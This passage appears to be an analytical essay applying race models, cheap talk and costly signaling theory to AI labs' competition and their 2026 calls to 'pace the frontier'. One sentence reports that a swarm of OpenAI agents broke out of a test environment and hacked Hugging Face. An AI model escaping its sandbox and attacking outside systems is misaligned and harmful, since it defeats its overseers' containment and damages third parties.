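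In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same two economists assume that stopping is permanent, so a firm that stops can't resume if its rival cheats. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows the other will follow. If detection takes time, each firm would rather be the second to stop, and if the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes.

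Fudenberg and Koh then added the possibility that a rival is the type that never stops racing. When trust is low, two firms race to disaster even if both would like to stop. When trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race forever, and when it is high, two such firms are unlikely to race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help, because although it makes a firm's stop easier for the rival to notice, it also means the firm loses less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped first.

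### When a careful developer is easy to beat

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that must complete a fixed number of steps to win a prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer moves faster but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. If the prize can be won soon, it is worth far more than anything a developer earns along the way.

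Suppose an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, and *p* is the chance that it loses its payoff as a result of being unsafe. Payoffs are shares of the prize, adjusted for how soon it arrives. Two safe developers get 0.5 each, and two unsafe ones get 0.75(1 − *p*) each. If only one is unsafe, it gets 1.5(1 − *p*) and its safe rival gets almost nothing. Both developers do better if both are safe once *p* is above one third. But against a rival that is sure to be safe, a developer still does better by being unsafe until *p* reaches two thirds, so proving its caution below that level only shows a rival that the prize is easy to take.

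Han and his co-authors simulated a population in which developers copy whoever is doing better, rather than working out a best response. They found that safe development prevails only when *p* is above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers drift into unsafe work that leaves them worse off.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added a promise that developers can make before the race. It binds only if both sign. If one refuses, a developer that was willing to sign will usually race against it. A developer that signs and then cheats is penalized with a loss of speed. In their example, the cheat slows from 1.5 to 0.5, below a safe developer's speed of 1. If its partner has to impose the penalty, the partner slows down too. A partner that loses 0.3 still moves at 0.7, faster than the cheat, but one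 that loses 1 stops completely. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead.

This arrangement produced more safe development in the 33% to 78% range than penalties alone, and it left developers free to take risks when *p* was so low that everyone gained from speed. But the model assumes a way to detect broken promises during the race and a penalty large enough to cancel the gain from breaking them, and AI developers mostly lack both.

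### The number of rivals

In most of these models, more competitors mean more danger. In the table above, the risk is 0% for two ignorant teams and 60% for five. But the risk can fall with more competitors when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

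*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. The more firms there are, the larger the share each devotes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they keep racing because a catastrophe caused by another firm would hit them anyway. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical number and raises it when the number is above.

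According to a summary of their paper by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, a company that can convincingly commit to going slower and investing more in safety should lead its competitors to slow down as well, which can leave them all better off. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private firms. But the economists write that such commitments and cautious government projects improve welfare only "in some environments".

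The number of rivals may help explain that limit. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab chooses how much of its computing power it devotes to making its models more capable. All the labs share the risk of catastrophe. If they survive, one wins a prize, and every lab keeps a basic stake whoever wins. A lab is more likely to win if it gets there early.

When Alder slows a little, Birch becomes more likely to win. Extra speed may then gain Birch more, but Birch also has more to lose in a catastrophe. Gan shows that when *N* labs are running level, the fear of loss outweighs the gain, and Birch slows, only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the stake. With two labs, Birch always slows. With three, the prize has to be more than 3 times the stake, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, Birch speeds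 up. A developer can therefore expect a small slowdown to slow its rivals too if it has only one serious rival, but not if it has four.

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the competition so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research.

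### Why the models disagree

The models disagree partly about what a loser keeps. Rivals can easily exploit the careful developer in Han's model because the loser gets none of the prize, and the same is true of Armstrong's teams at full enmity. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning money whichever one leads, so each has something to protect. In Gan's model, a bigger prize makes every lab race harder to begin with, but it also makes rivals more likely to match a small slowdown, because they have more to lose.

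Shared harm matters less than one might expect. Han and his co-authors found nearly the same ranges when a setback hurt everyone as when it hurt only the careless developer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, firms race despite shared harm, as Tan's players do, for the same reason that *h* canceled out of Birch's choice when Alder was Fast.

Emery and his co-authors found that sharing responsibility for safety can make teams less careful. In Armstrong's model, only the winner's precautions count. If the loser's precautions count equally, each team's caution slows only that team, while its rival gets some of the benefit. When enmity is 0.9 and nobody knows anyone's capability, each team's safety level falls to 55% of its level in Armstrong's model, unless the teams were already completely safe.

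The models also reach different conclusions about secrecy, because they deal with different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are and can respond only by adjusting one final choice, and they are safer when they know less. Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to see each other to hold back, since each can then reward or punish what its rival is doing. A developer that wants credit for holding back a strong model may have to reveal both its capability and its conduct. When Anthropic disclosed Model 2, its rivals learned that it was holding something back and that it was further ahead than its products suggested.

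Rivals may respond differently to safety spending than to a slower pace. In Gan's model, if every lab had to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would raise their research from 50% to 75%, because each step forward would be less dangerous. The risk would still fall, from 75% to 54%, but by less than if the labs had kept to their old pace.

### When one rival agrees and another doesn't

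Suppose a third developer, Cedar, joins the race in Armstrong's model. Everyone's capability is public and *e* = 1. Alder leads Birch by 0.2 and Cedar by 0.3, so Alder's safety level is 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If Alder persuades Birch to be completely safe whatever happens, it still has to stay ahead of Cedar, so it can raise its safety only to 0.3 and the risk falls to 70%. If it persuades Cedar but not Birch, the risk stays at 80%. If it persuades both, it can be completely safe and still win, and the risk disappears, so most of the reduction in risk comes when the second rival agrees.

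Partial agreement achieves more in Gan's model, because every lab adds to the danger, not just the winner. When one of three labs cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that held all three to the slow pace would bring it down to 6%. Most of the fall to 57% comes directly from the first lab's slowdown. If the other two labs had ignored it, the risk under Gan's formula would still be about 61%, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points.

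If a second lab joins the first and the third carries on at full speed, the same formula gives about 39%. But the third lab would slow down in this model. At full speed, it would finish more than four years ahead of the others and have about a 96% chance of winning the prize, so it could slow down a great deal and still win comfortably. In Gan's model, however, each lab chooses one pace and keeps to it. Before slowing down, a real third lab would also have to believe that the other two wouldn't speed up again.

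## Statements that cost nothing to make

A lab that wants its rivals to believe it will develop AI slowly can tell them so. Game theorists call such a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. If Alder's chief executive posts that AI companies should all be more careful, the post takes a minute to write, and Alder can still train any model it likes the next day. Under some conditions, though, Birch should act on words alone.

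### When cheap talk informs

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. Suppose Alder's tests have shown it how dangerous the newest models are, on a scale from 0 to 1, while Birch considers every value equally likely. Birch wants to set its caution equal to the danger, but Alder wants Birch's caution to exceed the danger by β.

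Let β be 0.1. If Birch believed any number it heard, Alder would add 0.1 to the true figure. Birch would expect this and subtract 0.1, so Alder would add more, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing. But Alder can still convey information with broad categories. Suppose it says "mild" when the danger is below 0.3 and "serious" when it is above. Birch then sets its caution at the average danger for each word, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, Alder wants Birch's caution to be 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Below 0.3 it prefers "mild" and above 0.3 it prefers "serious", so it has no reason to lie.

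The dividing line between "mild" and "serious" is at 1/2 − 2β. Once β reaches 1/4, "mild" disappears, and Birch learns nothing because Alder would say "serious" whatever it found. If β is only 0.01, Alder can use up to seven words with distinct meanings. An AI developer's β includes whatever it would gain commercially from a slower rival, so it may well be large. A positive β also makes reassurance more informative than alarm. When β is 0.1, "mild" narrows the danger to a range of 0.3, while "serious" leaves a range of 0.7.

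Economists call a statement of intent *self-signaling* if the speaker wants it to be believed only if it is true, a test that Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin gave in 1996. When a phone call drops and one person texts "I'll call you back", she wants the other to wait only if she is going to call, because otherwise they would both sit waiting. The other person can therefore believe her, even though she would face no penalty for lying. A statement is *self-committing* if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what she said.

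### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a promise to cooperate can be self-committing without being self-signaling. The assurance game between Alder and Birch, with *h* = 3 and *m* = 1, is an example. Alder's payoffs are:

| Alder's plan | If Birch is Careful | If Birch is Fast | Alder's gain from Birch's caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | −3 | 6 |
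| Fast | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Alder wants Birch to be Careful whatever Alder itself plans to do. If Alder thinks saying "we will be careful" might help, it will say it whether it has decided to hold back or to race. Birch therefore can't learn Alder's plan from the statement.

One reply is that Alder may not have settled on a plan before it speaks. If it expects Birch to believe it, it gets 3 by keeping its word and only 2 by breaking it, so it has a reason to break its word only if it doubts that Birch will be Careful. Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument forceful but suspected that talk would help players cooperate anyway. In laboratory experiments published in 2000, Gary Charness found that pairs often reached the better equilibrium when one player could announce a choice first. If both players want the same equilibrium and are unsure only about what the other expects, an announcement may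 be enough to get them there.

Words are much less useful when Birch is unsure of Alder's type. Suppose Alder might be an opportunist for whom *h* and *m* are both 1. An opportunist gets 4 by racing if Birch is careful and 0 if Birch races too, so it also promises to be careful, and then it races. If Birch thinks 30% of developers in Alder's position are opportunists, a promise can make it at most 70% sure that Alder will be careful. That is enough if Birch needs to be 50% sure, but not if *h* is 2.2 for Birch and it needs to be 83% sure. If Birch thinks 60% are opportunists, it can't be more than 40% sure, so it will race no matter what Alder says.

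### When a rival suspects exaggeration

Alder might do better to talk about the danger than about its own plans, because the more a rival fears a race, the less assurance it needs before it holds back. But Alder has an interest in exaggerating the danger, and Birch knows this.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, deals with this suspicion. In the model, two competing labs each have a private system that warns them of risks from future AI. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The first result is a "hysteresis trap", hysteresis being the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it demands more evidence of risk before acting than it is ever likely to get. Even compelling warnings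 then fail to produce joint action.

The other result is that a lab can undermine trust in its evidence by disclosing results selectively to make the warning look more severe. As an invented example, suppose Birch thinks there is a 20% chance that Alder's model is dangerous, and a test gives an alarming result 50% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. If Alder ran one test and it was alarming, Birch should raise its estimate to about 56%. But if Birch assumes Alder ran ten independent tests and reported only that at least one was alarming, it should raise its estimate to only about 28%, because ten tests of a safe model would produce at least one alarming result 65% of the time.

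The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. That is more encouraging for the leading American companies, which are close to one another in capability, than for a developer with a long lead, which may be the first to see a new danger and the hardest to check.

### When a rival believes the warning

If a lab proves that a danger is real, rivals have no reason to suspect exaggeration, but they may still speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can prove it has found a dangerous capability. Publishing a warning lets outside defenders protect themselves. But advanced labs are more likely to find such capabilities, so a rival may also take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind.

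Suppose 60% of labs with such a finding are advanced, and a rival speeds up if it thinks a warning's sender is more than 50% likely to be advanced. If every lab had to publish its findings, the rival would speed up after every warning. When warnings are voluntary, advanced labs publish less often than others because they lose more if the rival speeds up. Suppose they lose twice as much, and the benefit of publishing a warning equals what a less advanced lab loses when the rival speeds up. Under Ding's formulas, the rival then speeds up after one warning in four. Doubling the benefit of publishing doubles both the number of warnings and the share that make the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often.

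Ding shows that voluntary warnings can still lower the expected risk of a shared accident, even though they sometimes provoke a rival, if a lab's only reason to publish them is to reduce its own risk from that accident. Such a lab would stay silent if provoking the rival would do more harm than the warning would prevent. A lab offered an outside reward for publishing may issue the warning anyway.

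OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". Ding cites the remark to show how a competitor can hear a safety warning as an advertisement, but notes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The evidence that OpenAI responds to news of other people's progress is clearer. OpenAI says it started an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of an outside breakthrough.

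### The statements of September 2026

Employees of the companies called for a slower pace before their chief executives did. According to IFP, an American think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

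On September 8, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

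Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time that Saturday. According to Berkowitz's timeline of the replies, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed working through. Altman gave more detail in a longer post late on Sunday, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing".

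The four heads of the leading labs agreed in public much more than they offered to do alone:

| Speaker | What he said his company would do alone | What he said needed other companies or governments |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have | Common standards and limits on the pace of progress in democracies, then agreements with authoritarian governments |
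| Altman | Give evaluators the same access, write safety cases before certain training runs, and start without waiting for a law | Consistent federal rules, and government support internationally |
| Musk | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Hassabis | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that OpenAI was already writing them before reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make its models significantly more capable. Altman wrote that pacing meant accepting a slower pace than would otherwise be possible, but not stopping. He gave no figure for how much slower.

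Amodei's only unilateral commitment in the essay was to let others check Anthropic's work. He left limits on the pace of progress to the industry-wide step, parts of which he thought would need government support. Competitors that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law, so he asked Washington for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

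He also wrote that if the American companies together slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. In the same essay he estimated that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But in November he wrote that the American lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his own figures, the American companies probably couldn't gain that much time without China's cooperation.

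He didn't expect that cooperation to come easily. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible international agreement. Getting rival governments to test models before release would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still, although it comes closest to the slowdown in his title.

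### What a rival could learn from the agreement

In every version of the game between Alder and Birch, including the prisoner's dilemma, both companies do better if both are Careful than if both are Fast. An opportunist that would race against a careful rival can therefore sincerely say that everyone should slow down. When four chief executives endorse joint restraint, their rivals learn little about which of them would hold back if the others did.

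In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations described a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But a company that would slow down if it had that assurance is in an assurance game, and statements that cost nothing to make could help only in that kind of game.

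If the companies are in a coordination game, the nine hours of replies may have helped. Each chief executive learned that the others had publicly said they wanted the same outcome, and knew that the others had seen his own reply. But players can use talk to settle on an equilibrium only if they know which actions it requires. "Pacing" was not tied to any training run, date or rate of progress, so a company could endorse it and still believe its current plans were slow enough.

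Even Dave Karpf, a critic of Amodei, thought his alarm was sincere (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). A rival that agrees should conclude that Anthropic puts *h* high, and so would probably match restraint if it saw it. But the rival shouldn't conclude that Anthropic will restrain itself first, because someone who sincerely fears a race may keep racing for fear that a less careful company will win. The essay also gave rivals a reason to hurry, because Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer as it helped to build its successors. If Ding is right, a competitor may fully believe the warning and still respond mainly to the news of progress.

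A real scare doesn't necessarily slow a race either. Tan predicted in 2025 that a "warning shot", a disaster too small to end the race, would do little to change a winner-takes-all contest unless it changed the payoffs, for example by leading regulators to make developers liable for harm. The incident at Hugging Face led the chief executives to talk about danger, but their talk alone didn't make racing less profitable.

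Karpf also thought Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic. He wrote that the company was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters, and wasn't worried enough to delay going public. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

If the aim was to protect a lead, a rival could still conclude that the leader has a selfish reason to keep to a common speed limit, at least until a competitor gets close, because such a limit tends to preserve the existing order. Companies that trail the leader have less reason to sign. But they gain if the leader slows down, so they have a selfish reason to applaud the idea whether or not they mean to slow down themselves. OpenAI's support therefore doesn't rule out this explanation, even though Karpf described Anthropic as beating OpenAI.

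Others thought the companies were preparing for regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Vice President JD Vance said the companies' requests for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

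If this explanation is right, the statements were aimed at Congress, and a rival learns mainly that the speakers expect rules and want to help write them. The rival has little reason to slow down early, because a law would slow everyone at the same time, and it may do better to hire its own lobbyists. With the president so dismissive, it could also doubt that a law was coming. It would then learn almost nothing about the next year from a promise to slow down under such a law.

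Late on Saturday David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The next day Altman posted that OpenAI didn't need to wait. Rivals could learn more from this post than from his first reply, because a company that only wanted a law would have had less reason to write it. But an opportunist hoping that Anthropic would slow down first could have posted the same words.

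The talk may have had some financial cost. Martin noted that AI stocks fell that week, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to want investors to expect rapid growth.

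## Signals that cost something to send

An opportunistic developer can quickly copy a rival's post about slowing down, but it will be more reluctant to copy an act that costs money. Economists have worked out when such an act proves that a developer's restraint is sincere.

In 1973 Michael Spence used education as an example of a costly signal. Suppose employers can't tell able workers from weaker ones, and pay graduates 10 more than everyone else over a career. A degree costs an able student 6 in money and effort, and a weaker student 12. The able student would gain 4 by enrolling and the weaker one would lose 2, so only able students enroll. Employers are then right to pay graduates more, even if the degree taught them nothing. If the degree cost both students 6, both would enroll and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart. A signal therefore separates two types only when sending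 it is worthwhile for one and not for the other.

### The price of proof

Suppose Birch will race unless Alder convinces it to hold back. A careful Alder (*h* = 3, *m* = 1) gets −2 if both race and 3 if both hold back, so it gains 5 by convincing Birch. An opportunistic Alder (*h* = 1, *m* = 1) gets 0 if both race and 4 if it races while Birch holds back, so it gains 4.

If Alder deletes a finished model worth 4.5 to it, Birch can infer that Alder is careful, because an opportunist would have ended up 0.5 worse off. Deleting a model worth 3 would prove nothing, since an opportunist would still come out 1 ahead. If the model were worth 6, even a careful Alder would keep it. Deletion therefore separates the two types only if the model is worth between 4 and 5, and the careful developer then loses at least four fifths of what it gains.

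The same calculation works for other values of *h*. If both types have the same *m*, the careful developer gains 1 + *h* + *m* by convincing its rival, and the opportunist gains 3 + *m*. The careful developer has to spend at least what the opportunist stands to gain, so it can keep at most *h* − 2, which is 3 if *h* is 5 but only 0.2 if *h* is 2.2. A company that only slightly prefers joint restraint therefore has little reason to spend that much on proof, even if it is sincere.

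Alder can keep more if it spends the money on something that only a careful company wants. Suppose a safety research program costs 4.5, and its findings are worth 2 to a careful Alder and nothing to an opportunist. The program still deters the opportunist, but its net cost to a careful Alder is only 2.5. This is closer to Spence's students, because the signal costs the two types different amounts. But Birch has to be sure that an opportunist would get nothing out of the research, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product.

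### Binding an opportunist

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can back up a threat or a promise. It can *sink costs*, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can *tie its hands* by committing itself so publicly that its citizens will punish it for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

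Tying hands is cheaper for Alder too. Suppose it publicly promises to be Careful and Birch believes it. An opportunist gets 3 by keeping the promise and 4 by breaking it, so its temptation is only 1. Let *q* be the chance that somebody catches Alder breaking its word, and *L* what Alder then loses. Breaking the promise is worth 4 − *qL* on average, so even an opportunist keeps it if

*qL* ≥ 1.

If *L* is 2, the chance of getting caught has to be at least 50%. If that chance is only 10%, *L* has to be at least 10. A developer that keeps its promise never incurs *L*, so a careful Alder keeps the whole gain of 5, whereas deleting the model left it with 0.5.

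An opportunist would also make this promise, because joint restraint gives it 3 and a race gives it 0. Birch therefore learns nothing about Alder's type, but it can still rely on the promise if *q* and *L* are high enough, even if it distrusts Alder's chief executive or expects the board to replace him next year. If *q* and *L* are too low, Birch has to fall back on its opinion of the people in charge.

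The temptation to cheat can also grow. If racing alone would win a market worth 15 instead of 5, the opportunist gets 14 by cheating and 3 by keeping its word, so *qL* has to be at least 11. A promise that held through several ordinary product cycles could fail when one company comes close to a breakthrough.

### Four kinds of signal

Sunk costs and tied hands differ in two respects: when the sender incurs the cost, and whether the amount depends on what the sender does later. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that this leaves two other combinations. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied all four combinations to AI.

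| | Alder pays the same whatever it does later | The final cost depends on what Alder does later |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pays now | *Sunk cost:* it deletes a finished model | *Reducible cost:* it builds tools for slow, closely monitored training, which repay their price only if it trains that way |
| Alder pays later | *Installment cost:* it signs a ten-year lease on a testing center | *Tied hands:* it promises a pause and will lose customers if it breaks the promise |

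CSET's examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing checks on how data centers use their chips (installment costs) and research into interpretable models (reducible costs).

Reducible costs make it easier for the sender to do what it said it would. Quek compares them to packing your bags before threatening to move out. With installment costs, the sender can often stop paying, which matters a great deal for AI. A company that holds back a finished model loses revenue every week, but it can release the model at any time. The revenue it has already lost is a sunk cost, but it has only promised to keep giving up more. Quek notes that such installments may need tied hands to support them.

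He also tested which signals people believe. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults about two imaginary countries, one of which threatened war over territory. Each person read about one kind of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely the country was to carry out its threat. Compared with a cost of 0, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable at 10 but not at 2. Reducible costs made it more believable even at 2.

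An AI company's leaders know far more about their competitors than these volunteers knew about Country X, and a promise to hold back is different from a threat to fight. But the result is still a reason not to rely on small gestures. In an earlier experiment by Quek, in which people played for themselves, determined players sank costs more often, but opponents who saw this were no more likely to back down, so a signal that works in theory can fail because the other side doesn't draw the inference.

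### Holding back Claude in 2022

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, had trained a chatbot more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He decided not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME, Perrigo wrote that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. According to NDTV, Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" in February 2026 and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

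Those losses are clear only in hindsight, and the strength of a signal depends on what the sender expected to lose when it acted. In 2022 hardly anyone foresaw the demand for chatbots, and OpenAI itself presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview. Anthropic's choice to hold back its chatbot is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than a loss of billions would suggest. It is still some evidence, because an opportunist with a better chatbot than anything on the market would probably have released it.

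The bigger problem was that OpenAI, the competitor that mattered most, heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot but not that Anthropic was holding it back. According to *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told his staff to release one as fast as possible. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later, so the incomplete news may have led OpenAI to launch about four months sooner.

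Amodei thinks the world "gained a few months" because Anthropic waited to release its chatbot. It might have gained more if OpenAI had known about the decision, but announcing it would also have confirmed that Anthropic had a strong chatbot, and Altman might have hurried anyway.

Perrigo found that many in the AI safety community took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money. *Decoding Intentions* treated the lost revenue as an installment cost and praised the company for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had set off elsewhere. It gave less credit to the long safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-4, because the rush that followed ChatGPT had overshadowed the report.

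Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, citing the New York Times, recounts that Altman reprimanded her in an email, saying the paper put the company at risk during a federal investigation. He then reportedly misrepresented board members' views to one another to get her removed, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he was back within five days and Toner lost her seat.

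Altman objected to a director of OpenAI criticizing the company in public, which doesn't show that OpenAI thought Anthropic's restraint was fake. But he evidently saw praise for a competitor's caution as damaging to OpenAI, and nothing in either account suggests that he saw that caution as an invitation for OpenAI to be similarly cautious.

The decision also didn't predict much about how far Anthropic would push the technology. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes one critic's charge that Anthropic's leaders had led early investors and staff to expect only "second-best" models. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause training. According to Semafor, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense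 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The same record can also be read more charitably. Amodei told his interviewer that Anthropic felt free to release its own model once another company had started the arms race, which is how a careful player in an assurance game behaves. But an opportunist that was late to market would have behaved in much the same way from 2023 on.

### Restricting a dangerous model

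Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but still sold access to it. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial guide, the 12 founding members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and roughly 40 vetted operators of critical infrastructure could use the model at five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic gave up the extra revenue that a public release would have brought. If it lacked the chips to serve the public, it gave up very little. Pouladian (2026) argued in *The Compute Confession*, on the day of the announcement, that the restriction was primarily about hardware.

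A shortage of chips explains the restriction in April better than it does in September. By September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), Anthropic was selling a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, to anyone, while keeping Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards, for vetted organizations. If the two share an underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, answering a request takes about as many chips with looser safeguards as with strict ones, so a shortage wouldn't explain why Anthropic kept turning customers away from Mythos. The restriction lasted into another generation of models, so a rival would have been right to take it seriously in April.

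It is harder to say whether an opportunist would have done the same. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison, an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that restricting it "sounds necessary to me". But the more obviously necessary a precaution is, the less a rival can learn from a company's decision to take it. Any developer would fear the lawsuits and the political reaction if criminals used its product to break into hospitals. Birch can infer that Alder won't sell hacking tools to the public, which is worth knowing, but not that Alder will slow down its research.

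The Chinese company Moonshot went further in one respect, because it tried to keep the capability out of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the training data.

Competitors can test a released model's hacking skills themselves, which they can't do with a paused training run. But they can't tell whether Moonshot kept an unfiltered version for its own use. An opportunistic developer might well have filtered the data too, to avoid blame if criminals used the model. Nobody can say yet whether Moonshot will filter the data for later models.

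### A postponed share offering

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was holding off on going public that year while it continued its safety efforts, ABC News reported. A share offering brings in money for chips, so delaying one can count as restraint. Outsiders can also roughly estimate the offering's date and price. Daily Sabah had reported that OpenAI was hoping for a valuation of around $1 trillion.

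But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had clashed with Altman earlier in the year over whether the company could meet the listing requirements so quickly. Both companies had wanted to list first, to shape how investors would value the business, and Anthropic had filed a week ahead. After that filing, Altman said in a television interview that he didn't want to rush. A company with unfinished accounts and a rival that had filed first might postpone for purely financial reasons, and would lose nothing by mentioning safety.

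Rivals would learn more from the postponement if OpenAI had stopped raising money altogether or had said which safety work it had to finish first. OpenAI can still borrow or sell shares privately, and competitors cannot connect the postponed offering to any change in how fast OpenAI trains its models. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering in November and raised $81 billion.

### Anthropic's steps in November 2026

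Eleven days after that debut, Amodei announced measures that Anthropic was taking alone. Besides delaying pretraining from November to January, the company had in recent months moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It had also made its models harder to steal, and would try out the 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next.

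News outlets gave different accounts of Anthropic's decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general releases, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported a delay in training. A rival that reads only the headlines could misunderstand what Anthropic had given up.

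Of these measures, tighter security is the weakest evidence that Anthropic is committed to restraint, because any company whose main asset is its model weights wants to protect them from theft. The staff transfers are stronger evidence, because an opportunist would want its best model builders building models. Competitors also have some chance of noticing the transfers, since they try to hire senior people and may learn what they work on. But Anthropic can move its staff back, and work on safeguards also helps to make a product that businesses will buy.

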